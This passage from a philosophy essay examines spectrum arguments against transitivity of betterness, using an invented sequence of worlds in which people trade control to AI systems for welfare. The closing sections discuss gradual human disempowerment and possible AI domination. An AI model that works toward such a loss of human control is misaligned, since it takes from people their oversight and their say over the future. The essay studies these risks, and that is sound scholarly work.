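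Voorhoeve and Binmore (2005), in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, reason similarly about Quinn's self-torturer, who supposedly can't feel the difference between any two neighboring settings of his device. If setting 0 causes no discomfort, and each setting feels exactly like the one before, then setting 1,000 causes no discomfort either. But setting 1,000 causes agony, so at least two neighboring settings must feel different.

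They also explain how Alice, the person wearing the device, could miss the difference. Suppose she feels slight discomfort 18% of the time at setting 10 and 19% of the time at setting 11. She would hardly notice the change in a short trial, but the extra discomfort is real, and she has to weigh it against the extra $10,000. Two settings could even feel identical when she switches between them, but different when she comes to each from setting 0.

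### Finding the step in an example

A simple formula can show where the sequence goes wrong. Like the figures for W0 to W20, it is illustrative and describes no real system:

V = control × welfare / (1 + welfare)

V is the overall value of a world. The fraction welfare / (1 + welfare) is one half when welfare is 1, and it approaches 1 as welfare grows. Control therefore sets a ceiling on V, and higher welfare brings V closer to that ceiling.

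| World | Welfare | Control | Value (V) | Change from the world before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 1 | 100 | 50.00 | |
| W1 | 2 | 95 | 63.33 | +13.33 |
| W2 | 4 | 90 | 72.00 | +8.67 |
| W3 | 8 | 85 | 75.56 | +3.56 |
| W4 | 16 | 80 | 75.29 | −0.26 |
| W5 | 32 | 75 | 72.73 | −2.57 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
| W9 | 512 | 55 | 54.89 | −4.87 |
| W10 | 1,024 | 50 | 49.95 | −4.94 |
| … | … | … | … | … |
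| W19 | 524,288 | 5 | 5.00 | −5.00 |
| W20 | 1,048,576 | 0 | 0.00 | −5.00 |

W3 is the best world. The step from W3 to W4 is the first that makes things worse, though only slightly. The extra welfare adds 4.18 points of value, and the lost control takes away 4.44. Every later step also makes things worse, because another doubling of welfare never makes up for the loss of 5 points of control. By W10 the value has fallen just below that of W0.

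With this formula, 17 of the 20 step judgments are false, but no single step makes the world worse by more than 5 points. Someone who rejects only one step judgment has to accept a much larger loss at that step, because it must cancel the gains from all the others. For example, in the threshold ranking described earlier, on which people govern themselves only if they have at least 50 points of control, the one bad step leads from W10, the best world, to W11, the worst.

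### Is such a break believable?

An opponent of transitivity could object that these small losses of control can't matter so much. W4 has twice the welfare of W3 and almost as much control, so how could it be worse?

The formula implies that the gain in this step is slightly too small, which is a reasonable answer. If welfare had risen to 18 instead of 16, W4 would have had a value of 75.79 and the step would have been an improvement.

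The next step is harder to defend. W4 has a value of 75.29, but a world with 75 points of control always has a value below 75. So no rise in welfare, not even a trillionfold one, could make up for the loss of 5 points of control. The same is true of every later step.

Pummer calls this kind of view hypersensitive and discusses two ways of arriving at it in the case of pain. In the first, a longer pain is always worse, but its badness approaches a limit, so extra years eventually add almost nothing. In the second, duration has no such limit, but a slight difference in intensity can outweigh any difference in duration. The formula for V resembles the first, with welfare in place of duration.

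Pummer finds both views implausible. Against a limit on the badness of duration, he uses an example from Caspar Hare. Suppose that if a coin lands heads, you die at once, and if it lands tails, you suffer for a very long time and then die. You can choose to get a candy bar before you die if the coin lands heads, but then you suffer for many times as long if it lands tails. It seems obvious that you should refuse if the extra suffering is long enough. But if the badness of duration has a limit, and the original suffering is already long enough, any amount of extra suffering would be less bad than the candy bar is good.

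A limit on the value of welfare may be easier to accept. If the numbers stood for income, most people would agree that the millionth unit matters much less than the second. But in the delegation sequence, welfare covers everything that makes a life go well except having a say. The formula implies that doubling welfare between W19 and W20 would add about 0.000005 points of value even if control stayed at 5. Anyone using the formula has to explain why such a large improvement in people's lives would count for almost nothing.

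Pummer replies that giving up transitivity doesn't avoid hypersensitivity. W1 is better than W0, but W20 isn't, so somewhere in the sequence a world that is better than W0 must be followed by one that isn't, even though the second has twice the welfare of the first and only 5 fewer points of control. With the formula for V, this happens between W9 and W10. With the ten-step rule, under which control decides between worlds more than ten steps apart, it happens between W10 and W11. Transitivity adds only that the step between those two worlds can't be an improvement.

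Pummer applies the argument to pain. Three years of torture are worse than two. If a slight reduction in intensity never matters as long as the duration rises enough, then some longer period of slightly milder pain is also worse than the two years of torture. The same is true of some even longer period of pain that is slightly milder still, and so on down to the hangnail. Each comparison is with the same two years of torture, so the argument does not depend on transitivity. Anyone who denies that hangnails could be worse than torture has to say that, at some point, a slight reduction in intensity matters more than any increase in duration.

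Pummer denies that we find this argument convincing only because we already believe in transitivity. Transitivity implies the principle he uses, but not the reverse, since the principle applies only where the difference in intensity is slight. He thinks the principle appeals to us because it treats like cases alike: if extra duration can outweigh a slight difference in intensity when we compare two neighboring pains directly, it should also be able to when we compare each of them with a third pain.

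Someone who accepts the Essentially Comparative View could still treat these cases differently. Under the ten-step rule, W11 is worse than W0 because the two worlds are too far apart, a reason that doesn't apply to W10 and W11. Pummer points out that Temkin defends the Essentially Comparative View but still finds transitivity plausible, so the view needn't make this principle implausible either. That won't convince someone already sure of the ten-step rule, but they can't dismiss transitivity on the ground that every break is absurd, because the rule also has a break.

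Pummer concludes that the pain spectrum gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity. He admits that people who keep it must still give up something that seems true.

### When no amount is enough

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz have studied value superiority, the idea that no amount of one good can match another. In its strong form, any amount of the superior good is better than any amount of the inferior one, while the weak form requires a large enough amount of the superior good. The same distinction applies to bad things. Knutsson, who uses the term "lexicality", finds it plausible that some of the worst forms of torture are worse than any amount of mild discomfort.

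The formula for V implies weak superiority. W0 has a value of 50, and no world with 50 or fewer points of control can reach that value, so W0 is better than all such worlds however high their welfare. But full control alone doesn't make a world better than all of them. A world with 100 points of control and a welfare of 0.5 has a value of 33.3, while a world with 50 points of control and a welfare of 4 has a value of 40.

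Suppose W0 is superior to worlds without human control, meaning that it is better than any of them, however high their welfare. Then at some step no rise in welfare can make up for the lost control, even though the step lowers control by only 5 points. Otherwise we could choose a large enough rise at every step and reach a world without control by improvements alone. By transitivity that world would be better than W0, which contradicts the assumption.

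However, the endpoint judgment doesn't require superiority. The judgment is that W20, with a welfare of about a million, is worse than W0. Someone could accept this and still think that a world with no control and a welfare of a trillion would be better than W0. They have to say that doubling welfare is not enough at some step, but they don't have to say that no increase would be enough.

Handfield makes a similar change to the pain spectrum in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*. He compares a month of excruciating torture with a mosquito bite that lasts a fixed number of years, because he thinks Temkin's claim about mosquito bites of any duration is much more controversial.

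### Zeno's paradox

The same kind of formula can show how the reductions in pain might never reach a hangnail, as Binmore and Voorhoeve objected in *Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox* (2003). Suppose the badness of a pain is its intensity × years / (1 + years), where torture has an intensity of 100 and a hangnail has an intensity of 1. These numbers are made up too. Now make each pain twice as long as the one before, but halve the size of the reduction in intensity each time:

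| Years | Intensity | Badness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50.0 |
| 2 | 87.5 | 58.3 |
| 4 | 81.25 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 78.125 | 69.4 |
| 16 | 76.5625 | 72.1 |
| … | … | … |

Each pain is milder than the one before and also worse, because it lasts longer. However far we continue the table, the intensity never falls to 75, let alone to 1. The badness of a hangnail never reaches 1, however long it lasts, so no hangnail is worse than the year of torture. Someone who judges pains by this formula can agree that every pain in the table is worse than the one before, and that the torture is worse than any hangnail, without violating transitivity.

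Rachels and Temkin assume that it is better to have a pain than one that is only a little milder but lasts much longer. This could mean that for every pain, there is *some* small reduction in intensity that a longer duration would outweigh. The table fits that claim, because the reduction can get smaller each time. But the assumption could also mean that a longer duration would outweigh the *same* reduction, such as 5 points, for every pain. Carlson's answer, that steps of a fixed size do reach the mild pain, needs this stronger claim, which he thinks is just as plausible.

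The stronger claim is false under the formula for pain. Suppose we start with the year of torture and reduce the intensity by 5 points at a time, making each pain long enough to be worse than the last. We can't get below an intensity of 55, because the badness of a pain with an intensity of 50 stays below 50 however long it lasts, and the year of torture is worse than that. At that point, a 5-point reduction outweighs any increase in duration, so the Zeno objection leads back to hypersensitivity once the steps have a fixed size.

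In *Vaulting Intuition*, a later review of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve (2013) points out a practical difficulty with small steps of a fixed size. Temkin asks whether anyone would really choose four years of pain at intensity 596 over two years at 597. If each step lowers the intensity by one point and doubles the duration, then after 33 steps the pain lasts longer than the present age of the universe, and its intensity is still 564.

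Voorhoeve thinks we can trust our judgments only about pains that last not much longer than a normal life. One of his reasons is that someone who lived for many thousands of years might change so much that they would no longer be the same person. A spectrum that fits within a human life needs larger steps, so it is less obvious that every step makes things worse. Temkin suggests that seven steps might be enough to get from one year of torture to 128 years of mosquito bites, just as seven steps of two inches separate a very short man from a very tall one. Voorhoeve replies that Temkin gives no support for this analogy. Rachels's example of nine headaches fits Voorhoeve's limit on duration better, since the longest headache lasts only a day.

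Delegation could also proceed in shrinking steps. In another invented example, a society gives up half as much control at each step as at the one before, so its control falls from 100 points to 87.5, then to 81.25, and so on, without ever reaching 75. One can therefore consistently believe both that some further transfer to AI would always be small enough to be worth making and that people should never have less than 75 points of control.

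### Worlds that can't be ranked

Without completeness, there may be no step that makes things worse. We can see this by giving each world a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose each range extends 3 points on either side of V, and one world is better than another only if its whole range is higher:

| World | Range of values |
|---|---|
| W0 | 47.0 to 53.0 |
| W1 | 60.3 to 66.3 |
| W2 | 69.0 to 75.0 |
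| W3 | 72.6 to 78.6 |
| W4 | 72.3 to 78.3 |
| … | … |
| W19 | 2.0 to 8.0 |
| W20 | −3.0 to 3.0 |

The first two steps are clear improvements. At each of the other 18 steps, the ranges of the worlds before and after it overlap, so the two are incomparable. W0 is better than W20 even though no step makes things worse.

Two incomparable things are not equally good, because if they were, a small improvement to one would make it better than the other. Handfield illustrates this with an imaginary subject who compares twelve pains, from excruciating torture through food poisoning, flu and migraine to a mosquito bite. Each is milder than the one before but lasts longer. Between neighboring pains, he usually prefers the shorter, sharper one, yet he prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. But he can't decide between a long bout of flu and an even longer migraine. Whichever he has, he won't swap it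 for the other, even for a small payment. Ruth Chang might call such options "on a par" rather than incomparable, but Handfield sets this distinction aside.

Handfield's subject is also undecided at one other point in the list. The delegation sequence shows why one undecided point would not be enough. Suppose W9 and W10 were the only incomparable neighbors, and every other step were an improvement. W9 would be better than W0, W0 is better than W20, and W20 would be better than W10. By transitivity, W9 would be better than W10, so the two would not be incomparable.

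Two incomparable pairs are enough, but they have surprising consequences. Suppose W3 and W4 are also incomparable, and the other 18 steps are improvements. If W9 were better than W0, the same reasoning would make it better than W10. So W9 can't be better than W0, even though it has 512 times the welfare and more than half the control. Every world from W4 to W9 must be incomparable with every world outside that group. The table of ranges avoids this by spreading the incomparability over 18 steps, which makes W4, for instance, better than W0.

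But the ranges don't remove the hypersensitivity. However much we raised the welfare of a world with 75 points of control, its range would never rise above 72 to 78. That overlaps with W4's range, so more welfare could never make that world better than W4. Pummer considers this only slightly less implausible than saying the world would always be worse. Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that incomparable neighbors can block the argument. But they argue that in the typical case, where one end of the spectrum is radically inferior to the other, this requires "radical incommensurability", a significant drawback that earlier defenders had not acknowledged.

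Incomparable worlds also raise the question of how to choose between them. Handfield recommends keeping what you have unless the alternative is better, a rule that the economist Michael Mandler has studied. With the ranges in the table, a society that followed this rule would move from W0 to W2 and stop there, and no world in the sequence is better than W2. A society that was willing to move between incomparable worlds could go all the way to W20, which is worse than W0, even though no single step made things worse.

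### Why would the steps still seem better?

Incomparability doesn't explain why people think each step is an improvement. If neither of two worlds is better, we would expect people to hesitate between them or disagree about which is better. *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?* (Thomas 2021) raises this problem for all accounts that rely on incomparability or parity.

Writing about Parfit's populations, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) suggest that some items in the sequence are only "almost better" than the ones before them. "Almost better" isn't transitive, even though "better" is.

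The delegation sequence illustrates this, again with invented figures. Take the threshold ranking, which puts self-government first and welfare second, but suppose the threshold could lie between any two neighboring worlds. This gives 20 possible rankings. Each is transitive and rejects only the step that crosses its threshold.

Every step is therefore an improvement according to 19 of the 20 rankings, while W0 is better than W20 according to all 20. If all 20 rankings are reasonable, and one world is better than another only when every reasonable ranking agrees, then no step is strictly an improvement. But every step comes very close to being one, which would explain why people approve each step.

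Hájek and Rabinowicz compare their view with Condorcet's paradox, in which each voter has a transitive ranking but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the 20 rankings belonged to 20 voters, each step would win by 19 votes to 1, and W0 would beat W20 by 20 to 0.

### Is "better" vague?

Thomas attributes the appeal of the steps to the vagueness of "better". It may be indeterminate exactly how much control people need to govern themselves, just as it is indeterminate exactly how tall a person has to be to count as tall. The 20 rankings then represent 20 ways of making "better" precise.

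He illustrates the idea with supervaluationism, a popular theory of vagueness. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and indeterminate otherwise. In the example with 20 rankings, "W20 is worse than W0" is true. "W10 is better than W9" is indeterminate but nearly true, because only one ranking disagrees. "At least one step makes things worse" is also true, even though it is not true of any particular step that it makes things worse. Many people find this last result odd, but supervaluationists already say the same about a row of people who each differ in height by a millimeter. Someone in the row is the last tall person, but it is indeterminate who.

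This also explains how good reasoning can lead to a false conclusion. If we combine two or three nearly true statements, the result is still close to the truth, but each step may take us a little farther from it. W1 is better than W0 on 19 of the 20 rankings, W2 is better than W0 on 18, W10 on 10, W19 on one, and W20 on none.

To show that vagueness can produce a spectrum argument, Thomas invents a relation between pleasures. One pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. A series of pleasures could start with an ecstatic one and end with a barely noticeable one, with each slightly weaker than the one before and lasting twice as long. Each pleasure seems to outdo the one before, since such a small drop in intensity surely can't stop a pleasure from being ecstatic. But the last pleasure doesn't outdo the first, because it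 isn't ecstatic. Nobody would conclude that "outdoes" is not transitive. The problem comes from the vagueness of "ecstatic".

Thomas uses this example to answer Parfit and Rachels, who reject the comparison with the paradox of the heap because each step in a spectrum is supposed to make a difference. Each pleasure in Thomas's series also seems better than the one before, yet the explanation in that case is clearly vagueness.

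Temkin's subtler objection is that spectrums differ from the paradox of the heap. In the paradox, we gradually move away from clear cases of a heap, so it makes sense that we eventually reach something that isn't one. But the items in a spectrum keep getting better, so we seem to be moving in the wrong direction to reach something worse than the first. Thomas replies that the items don't determinately keep getting better. Along the spectrum, they gradually go from being better than the first under all ways of making "better" precise to being better under none.

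This seems a good reply, but it depends on what the acceptable rankings look like. On each of the 20 threshold rankings, losing control does serious damage at one step, and after that further steps are improvements again. On the formula for V, the worlds instead get better up to W3 and then steadily worse. Suppose all acceptable rankings have a single peak like this, possibly in different places. If the last step is an improvement on nearly all of them, then on those rankings all the earlier steps are improvements too, and W20 is better than W0. So it can't be the case that every ranking has a single peak, that W20 is worse than W0, and that it is nearly true of each step that it is an improvement. Thomas, who credits this objection to a referee, doesn't find the assumption of a single peak compelling for pleasures. It seems more natural for delegation, where many people would say there is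 a right amount and going further makes things steadily worse. Those people can't use near-truth to explain why every step looks like an improvement.

Handfield criticizes an earlier version of the vagueness view, which Christopher Knapp and Mozaffar Qizilbash proposed for pain. They suggest that a longer duration doesn't outweigh a reduction in intensity from awful pain to pain that isn't awful. Since "awful" is vague, some pains in the middle of the spectrum are borderline cases, and we can't say definitely that one of two borderline pains is worse. Handfield doubts this, because two pains could both be borderline awful even though one is definitely worse. He also objects that Knapp and Qizilbash rely on value superiority, which the argument against transitivity doesn't need.

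Handfield and Rabinowicz argue that vagueness has the same hidden drawback as incomparability, since it has to be "radical" to block the typical argument. In the example with 20 rankings, suppose we greatly increased the welfare of W10 without changing W9. W9 would still be better on the ranking whose threshold lies between them, so no increase in W10's welfare could make it fully true that the step from W9 to W10 is an improvement.

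Philosophers also disagree about whether vagueness and incomparability are different. Broome thinks vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts this and describes a model that allows both. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of what is puzzling about incomparable options. Thomas thinks his view is compatible with either position. Two neighboring options could be on a par even though it is nearly true that one is better, and vagueness would then explain why people are tempted to rank them.

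Pummer points out that recognizing vagueness doesn't settle which claim we should give up. Nobody who understands the word "bald" would say that one dense ponytail on a square inch of scalp keeps a head from being bald, but some people who understand "worse" believe that enough hangnails would be worse than torture. Likewise, someone could agree that "better than W0" is vague and still conclude that W20 is better than W0.

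Those who keep the endpoint judgment also need a way to choose. Handfield notes that the right method may depend on what vagueness is. Some philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries which we can't know. If they are right, one of the 20 rankings could be correct, and people would have to choose without knowing where the threshold lies. Each world from W0 to W19 is the best on exactly one ranking, and on that ranking the next world is the worst. For example, if the threshold is between W9 and W10, a society that stops at W9 has chosen the best world, but would have ended up in the worst by going one step further.

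## Are we misjudging the steps or the endpoint?

Someone can agree with Temkin that our judgments about a spectrum conflict with one another and still keep transitivity. Kagan (2015) takes this position in *The Costs of Transitivity* on most of Temkin's examples, although one involving infinity troubles him. Anyone who keeps transitivity this way has to decide whether to distrust a judgment about a step or the one about the endpoint. Research on how people make such comparisons gives some reason to doubt both.

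### The similarity heuristic

A choice is easy if one option is better in every respect. If each option is better in some respect, a quick way to decide is to ignore any respect in which they are about the same. The economist Ariel Rubinstein turned this idea into a procedure with three stages, which Voorhoeve and Binmore apply to Quinn's self-torturer:

1. If one option is better in every respect, choose it.
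2. If not, check whether the options are similar in one respect only. If they are, ignore that respect and choose by the other.
3. If this doesn't settle the matter, use some other method.

The second stage is the similarity heuristic. Suppose someone uses it to compare W0, which has control of 100 and welfare of 1, with W1, which has control of 95 and welfare of 2. These figures, like all the others in the sequence, are illustrative. The levels of control look similar, but welfare is twice as high in W1, so she ignores control and chooses W1. She does the same at each later step, and by W20 she has approved the loss of all 100 points of control without weighing any of them. When she compares W20 with W0 directly, the two worlds differ greatly in both respects, so she has to use another method. If control matters most to her, she chooses W0.

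This explanation may not fit the last few steps. If people judge similarity by proportion, the heuristic explains why they accept the early steps but not why they would accept the move from W19 to W20. The drop from 100 points to 95 is only 5%, but the drop from 10 to 5 is half of what remains, and the drop from 5 to 0 is all of it. Voorhoeve and Binmore notice the same difficulty with the self-torturer's money, because an extra $10,000 may look trivial to someone who already has $9,900,000.

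Voorhoeve (2007), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample*, uses a heuristic to explain the pain spectrum. Neighboring pains are similar in intensity but not in duration, so people decide by duration. In his later review of Temkin's book, Voorhoeve adds that the judgment about the two ends may also be unreliable. People give a pain's duration surprisingly little weight unless something draws their attention to it, and the contrast between torture and a mosquito bite draws their attention to intensity. He says we have reason to distrust at least one of these judgments, but he doesn't say which is false.

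### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence that people choose this way comes from Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*. The psychologist Amos Tversky used five gambles:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

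He printed the prizes as numbers but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The 25-cent difference in prize between neighboring gambles was therefore easy to see, but the difference in the chance of winning was not. He expected some people to choose between neighbors by the prize, and between a and e by the chance of winning.

Tversky first screened 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight whose choices fitted this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each made all ten comparisons 20 times. They knew they would play one of their chosen gambles for real money.

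Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, meaning that they chose one gamble over a second, the second over a third, and so on back to the first, each more than half the time. The pattern was statistically significant for five of them. The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but also chose e over a 85% of the time. Another said he took the higher prize when the gambles were close and the higher chance of winning when they were far apart. Asked whether this could make his choices intransitive, he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

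Tversky tested a new group of 36 students. Thirteen showed the pattern with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the differences in the chance of winning. We would expect this if people had been ignoring the original differences because they were small.

Tversky calls this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. His example is an employer who cares mainly about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. If two applicants are within 3 points of each other, she treats them as equally bright and hires the more experienced one. The ten-step rule is also a lexicographic semiorder, but with a very wide margin, since it ignores any difference in control of up to 50 points and decides by welfare. The employer has a good reason for her margin, because a gap of 2 points may be a measurement error. Measurement error can't justify the margin in the invented sequence, where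 W10 has exactly half the control of W0.

### Are the preferences really cyclic?

Because Tversky screened his participants, we can't infer from his experiment how common the pattern is. Later researchers also doubted whether he had found it at all. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, report that his conclusion remained controversial because of his statistical analysis. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) wrote that researchers still didn't agree that any situation produces systematic violations of transitivity. The main difficulty is telling real violations from random error.

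Another difficulty is that people can change their minds. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober imagine a professor who meets a student three times a week, always at whichever of two places is closer to where she has just taught. On Mondays the alumni center is closest, then the library, then the coffee shop. On Wednesdays the library is closest, then the coffee shop, then the alumni center, and on Fridays the coffee shop is closest, then the alumni center, then the library. Over many weeks, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two times out of three. Her preferences are cyclic by Tversky's standard, although they are transitive on any given day.

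Shifting preferences can explain only some patterns. If someone's preferences are transitive at every moment, then for any options x, y and z:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

Here P is the proportion of choices. Someone who chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time must therefore choose x over z at least 80% of the time. Tversky's first participant chose a over c 70% of the time, c over e 60%, and a over e only 15%, which gives 1.15, above the limit. But each proportion comes from only 20 choices, so a small excess could be chance. Regenwetter and colleagues reexamined Tversky's data and more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and found violations of the limit only about as often as chance would produce them.

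If they are right, there is less evidence for the heuristic, but Temkin's position is also weaker, because it depends on people holding all the judgments in a cycle at the same time. A person who wants different things on Monday and Friday is no more a counterexample to transitivity than a group of voters who disagree.

### Twenty-one more patients

Voorhoeve, Stefánsson and Wallace (2018), in *Similarity and the Trustworthiness of Distributive Judgments*, designed a test that doesn't depend only on cycles. They asked 82 people, mostly students, which of two groups of patients a health service should treat. They scored health from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), and treatment always restored perfect health.

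| Group | Health if untreated | Gain per patient | Patients | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.05 | 48 | 2.40 |
| B | 0.91 | 0.09 | 27 | 2.43 |
| C | 0.87 | 0.13 | 19 | 2.47 |
| D | 0.83 | 0.17 | 15 | 2.55 |
| E | 0.78 | 0.22 | 12 | 2.64 |

Treating B does slightly more good in total than treating A, and B's patients are also worse off. Every standard theory of fair distribution therefore favors B, whether it maximizes total welfare, gives priority to the worst off, or combines the two. Yet more than half of the participants mostly chose A over B, B over C, and C over D. One explained that treating A helped 21 more people and that the difference in severity was only 0.04.

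When the groups were farther apart, many participants helped the worse-off patients instead, so a majority preferred C to A. After leaving out three people who failed a basic check, Voorhoeve and colleagues found that 35.4% of participants made cyclic choices of the kind the heuristic predicts, while 5.1% made other cyclic choices. The heuristic best described 41.8% of participants.

Regenwetter and colleagues criticize tests that count one type of cycle against another, so the 35.4% may overstate how many people had truly cyclic preferences. The display may also have influenced people's choices, because it showed the number of patients in a much larger font than the health scores. But choosing A over B is hard to defend even without a cycle, since neither fairness nor total benefit supports it. That choice is good evidence that people can approve a step because they overlook a small difference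 that should have decided the matter.

The delegation sequence offers no such independent check. A theory that gives weight to both welfare and control could favor either world at each step. A person who ignores the lost 5 points may still reach the right answer, if doubling welfare is worth more than 5 points of control. Evidence that people use this heuristic therefore doesn't show which steps they misjudge. Under the illustrative formula that ranks W3 best, for example, the heuristic is right about the first three steps and wrong about the other 17.

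### Do the step judgments survive reflection?

Temkin replies that people's judgments about the pain spectrum are "extremely strong and not easily dislodged". If these judgments came from a careless shortcut, we might expect people to withdraw them once they looked at what they had ignored. But he thinks nobody who considers two neighboring pains carefully would choose the one that is barely milder and lasts twice as long. Similarly, a reader who has just heard about the similarity heuristic and now pays close attention to the 5 points will probably still choose W1 over W0.

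Temkin has informally polled his lecture audiences, but Voorhoeve replies that Temkin has no proper evidence about how people judge a fully described spectrum. A related puzzle is how to weigh one person's death against minor harms to a great many people. Voorhoeve knows of only one relevant study on this puzzle, by Cowell and colleagues, and only a minority of its respondents accepted both of the principles that produce the conflict.

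It is also unclear how much more we should trust a judgment because it survives reflection. Voorhoeve and Binmore report that when Tversky told participants their choices were intransitive, the participants typically thought they had made a mistake somewhere. But Voorhoeve and Binmore admit that the same people might feel drawn to make the same choices again, and might not know which one to change.

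To find out, they suggest that the self-torturer compare each setting of the device with a distant one, such as 0, rather than with its neighbors, and ask how much money would make him indifferent between the two. He would consider the settings out of order, so that no two similar ones came up in a row. For settings close to 0, he would use a different baseline. Since this assigns each setting an amount of money, the resulting ranking has to be transitive. He could then repeat this with another baseline to see if the ranking stays the same.

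Someone who sincerely follows the ten-step rule would fail this check. W5 is better than W12 when judged from W0, because W5 is better than W0 and W12 is worse. But W12 is better than W5 when judged from W10, because W12 is better than W10 and W5 is worse. Voorhoeve and Binmore would say that W10 is too close to W12 to be a baseline, since it invites the heuristic again. But that rules out comparisons between near neighbors, which are the ones Temkin trusts. Their method is useful to people who already doubt the step judgments but gives others little reason to doubt them.

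A simpler test, which nobody seems to have run, is to make the steps larger. We could ask people to compare W0 with W4, where they lose 20 points of control at once and welfare rises sixteenfold, then W4 with W8, and so on up to W20. If they accept all 20 single steps but reject some of these five larger ones, they were probably ignoring the small losses rather than weighing them.

### Accepting the endpoint

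Other philosophers accept every step judgment and the conclusion of the chain. Total utilitarians have to accept the conclusion if the totals support it. Alastair Norcross has defended the view that enough mild headaches are together worse than one person's death. He compares this with speed limits. A lower limit would save lives, but most people think it is acceptable to let some people die so that a great many others can arrive sooner.

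A critic can answer that drivers accept a small risk for their own convenience, which is different from letting one known person die to spare strangers a headache. This answer doesn't help much against W20, because the people who lose control in the delegation sequence are the same people who gain the welfare.

Huemer accepts the conclusion too, and tries to explain why it seems wrong. He thinks we often judge how bad something is by how much aversion we feel when we think about it, but our aversion doesn't grow in proportion to large quantities. Even if a billion years of pain is a thousand times worse than a million years, nobody can feel a thousand times as much aversion to it. We would therefore underestimate how bad a very long, mild pain is, however bad it really is. Huemer thinks we should put more trust in abstract principles such as transitivity, which don't depend on such feelings.

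This can't explain the whole pattern by itself. If people judged every outcome by how strongly they felt about it, each outcome would have a score, and their ranking would be transitive, though perhaps mistaken. The explanation works only if people judge the steps in another way, for example by reasoning that twice as much of nearly the same pain must be worse.

Applied to delegation, Huemer's argument would be that people underestimate W20 because they can easily picture having no say but can't picture a life a million times as good as the life in W0. Nobody can picture the difference between welfare of 524,288 and 1,048,576 either. Readers who approve the step from W19 to W20 rely on a rule that doubling is a big improvement, with no idea what the doubling would be like. Voorhoeve complains that Temkin uses numbers for pain and pleasure without explaining how anyone would measure them,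 and the same complaint applies to the later worlds in this sequence. We therefore have reason to doubt both the endpoint judgment and the last few step judgments.

People may also undervalue a large total when each person's share of it is small. In 1997, Choudhry and colleagues asked senior Canadian health professionals whether they would rather give 500 cancer patients 20 more years each or 10,000 patients one more year each. Both options total 10,000 years, but a substantial majority preferred to help the 500. Voorhoeve and colleagues again suspect the similarity heuristic. They suggest people may ignore one more year because it makes little difference to each patient, even when 10,000 patients receive it. This doesn't explain a preference for W0 over W20, because each person's gain in W20 is enormous.

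### Would people be worse off without control?

Some people who think about AI would accept something like W20 for more ordinary reasons. The world isn't zero-sum, they argue, so a group can lose relative power without becoming worse off. The European aristocracy lost much of its influence during the industrial revolution, but individual aristocrats didn't necessarily live worse, and most other people lived better. People who no longer work might live off property and investments, as pensioners do now, and trade with AI systems that have different goals. The law could protect them. Few of us fear being robbed by the rest of society today, even though it is far more powerful than any one of us.

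In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson reaches a similar view for different reasons. He thinks decisions should be judged by whether they are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, rather than by who makes them. Because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, it could be a grave mistake not to hand decisions to AI systems that reliably serve human interests. Even if human labor loses its value, people would still own capital by default, and they could tax whatever AI systems earn. But he expects this wealth to belong to a small fraction of people, and he is much more worried about cases where AI systems don't serve human interests.

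However, Davidson says delegation to well-behaved AI could increase people's effective control, so he isn't defending W20. He relies on people using their wealth and official positions to push for decisions that are good for them. In the terms of the delegation sequence, people in his scenario make few decisions but keep much of their ability to contest and reverse them. His argument is more a reason to doubt that each transfer of decisions lowers control by 5 points than a reason to be content with having no control.

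Those on the other side ask what would protect people's welfare once they had no control. If machines are better at almost everything, people may have little to offer in trade. If AI systems also earn higher returns on their investments, they could gradually come to own most of the capital. Legal rights would do little for people who can't enforce them. Chimpanzees could not have made a law to keep humans out of their forests. The aristocrats, by contrast, lost power to other people whose work and cooperation they could still buy, and many kept enough influence to defend their property.

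Another moral argument doesn't depend on how people fare. If AI systems have interests that matter in themselves, a future in which they flourish could be good even if humans lose influence. The table of invented worlds leaves this out because its welfare column covers only people. Including AI welfare could count for or against W20, because a world that leaves everything to AI might contain a great many contented AI systems or a great many miserable ones.

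### Control as a safeguard and as a good in itself

Bales mostly sets aside whether disempowerment would be bad, and notes that some cases might be desirable. A cruel dictator's loss of control is different from the loss of democratic control. But the three senses of disempowerment he distinguishes help show what people are disagreeing about when they evaluate W20.

| Sense | What happens to people | Does it happen in W20? |
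|---|---|---|
| Incapacitation | They lose the capacity to build a good life | No, since welfare is very high |
| Domination | AI systems have illegitimate power over them | Possibly |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the future | Yes |

Domination is the hardest to judge. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The coach has power over the players but doesn't disempower them, because they consent and the training is for their benefit. Power is more plausibly illegitimate if its holder could ignore people's interests or act against them. The AI systems in W20 could presumably do that, even if they never do. Some philosophers object to the possibility itself, as they would to having a kind master who could turn cruel at any time. Others would object only if the systems actually used their power this way.

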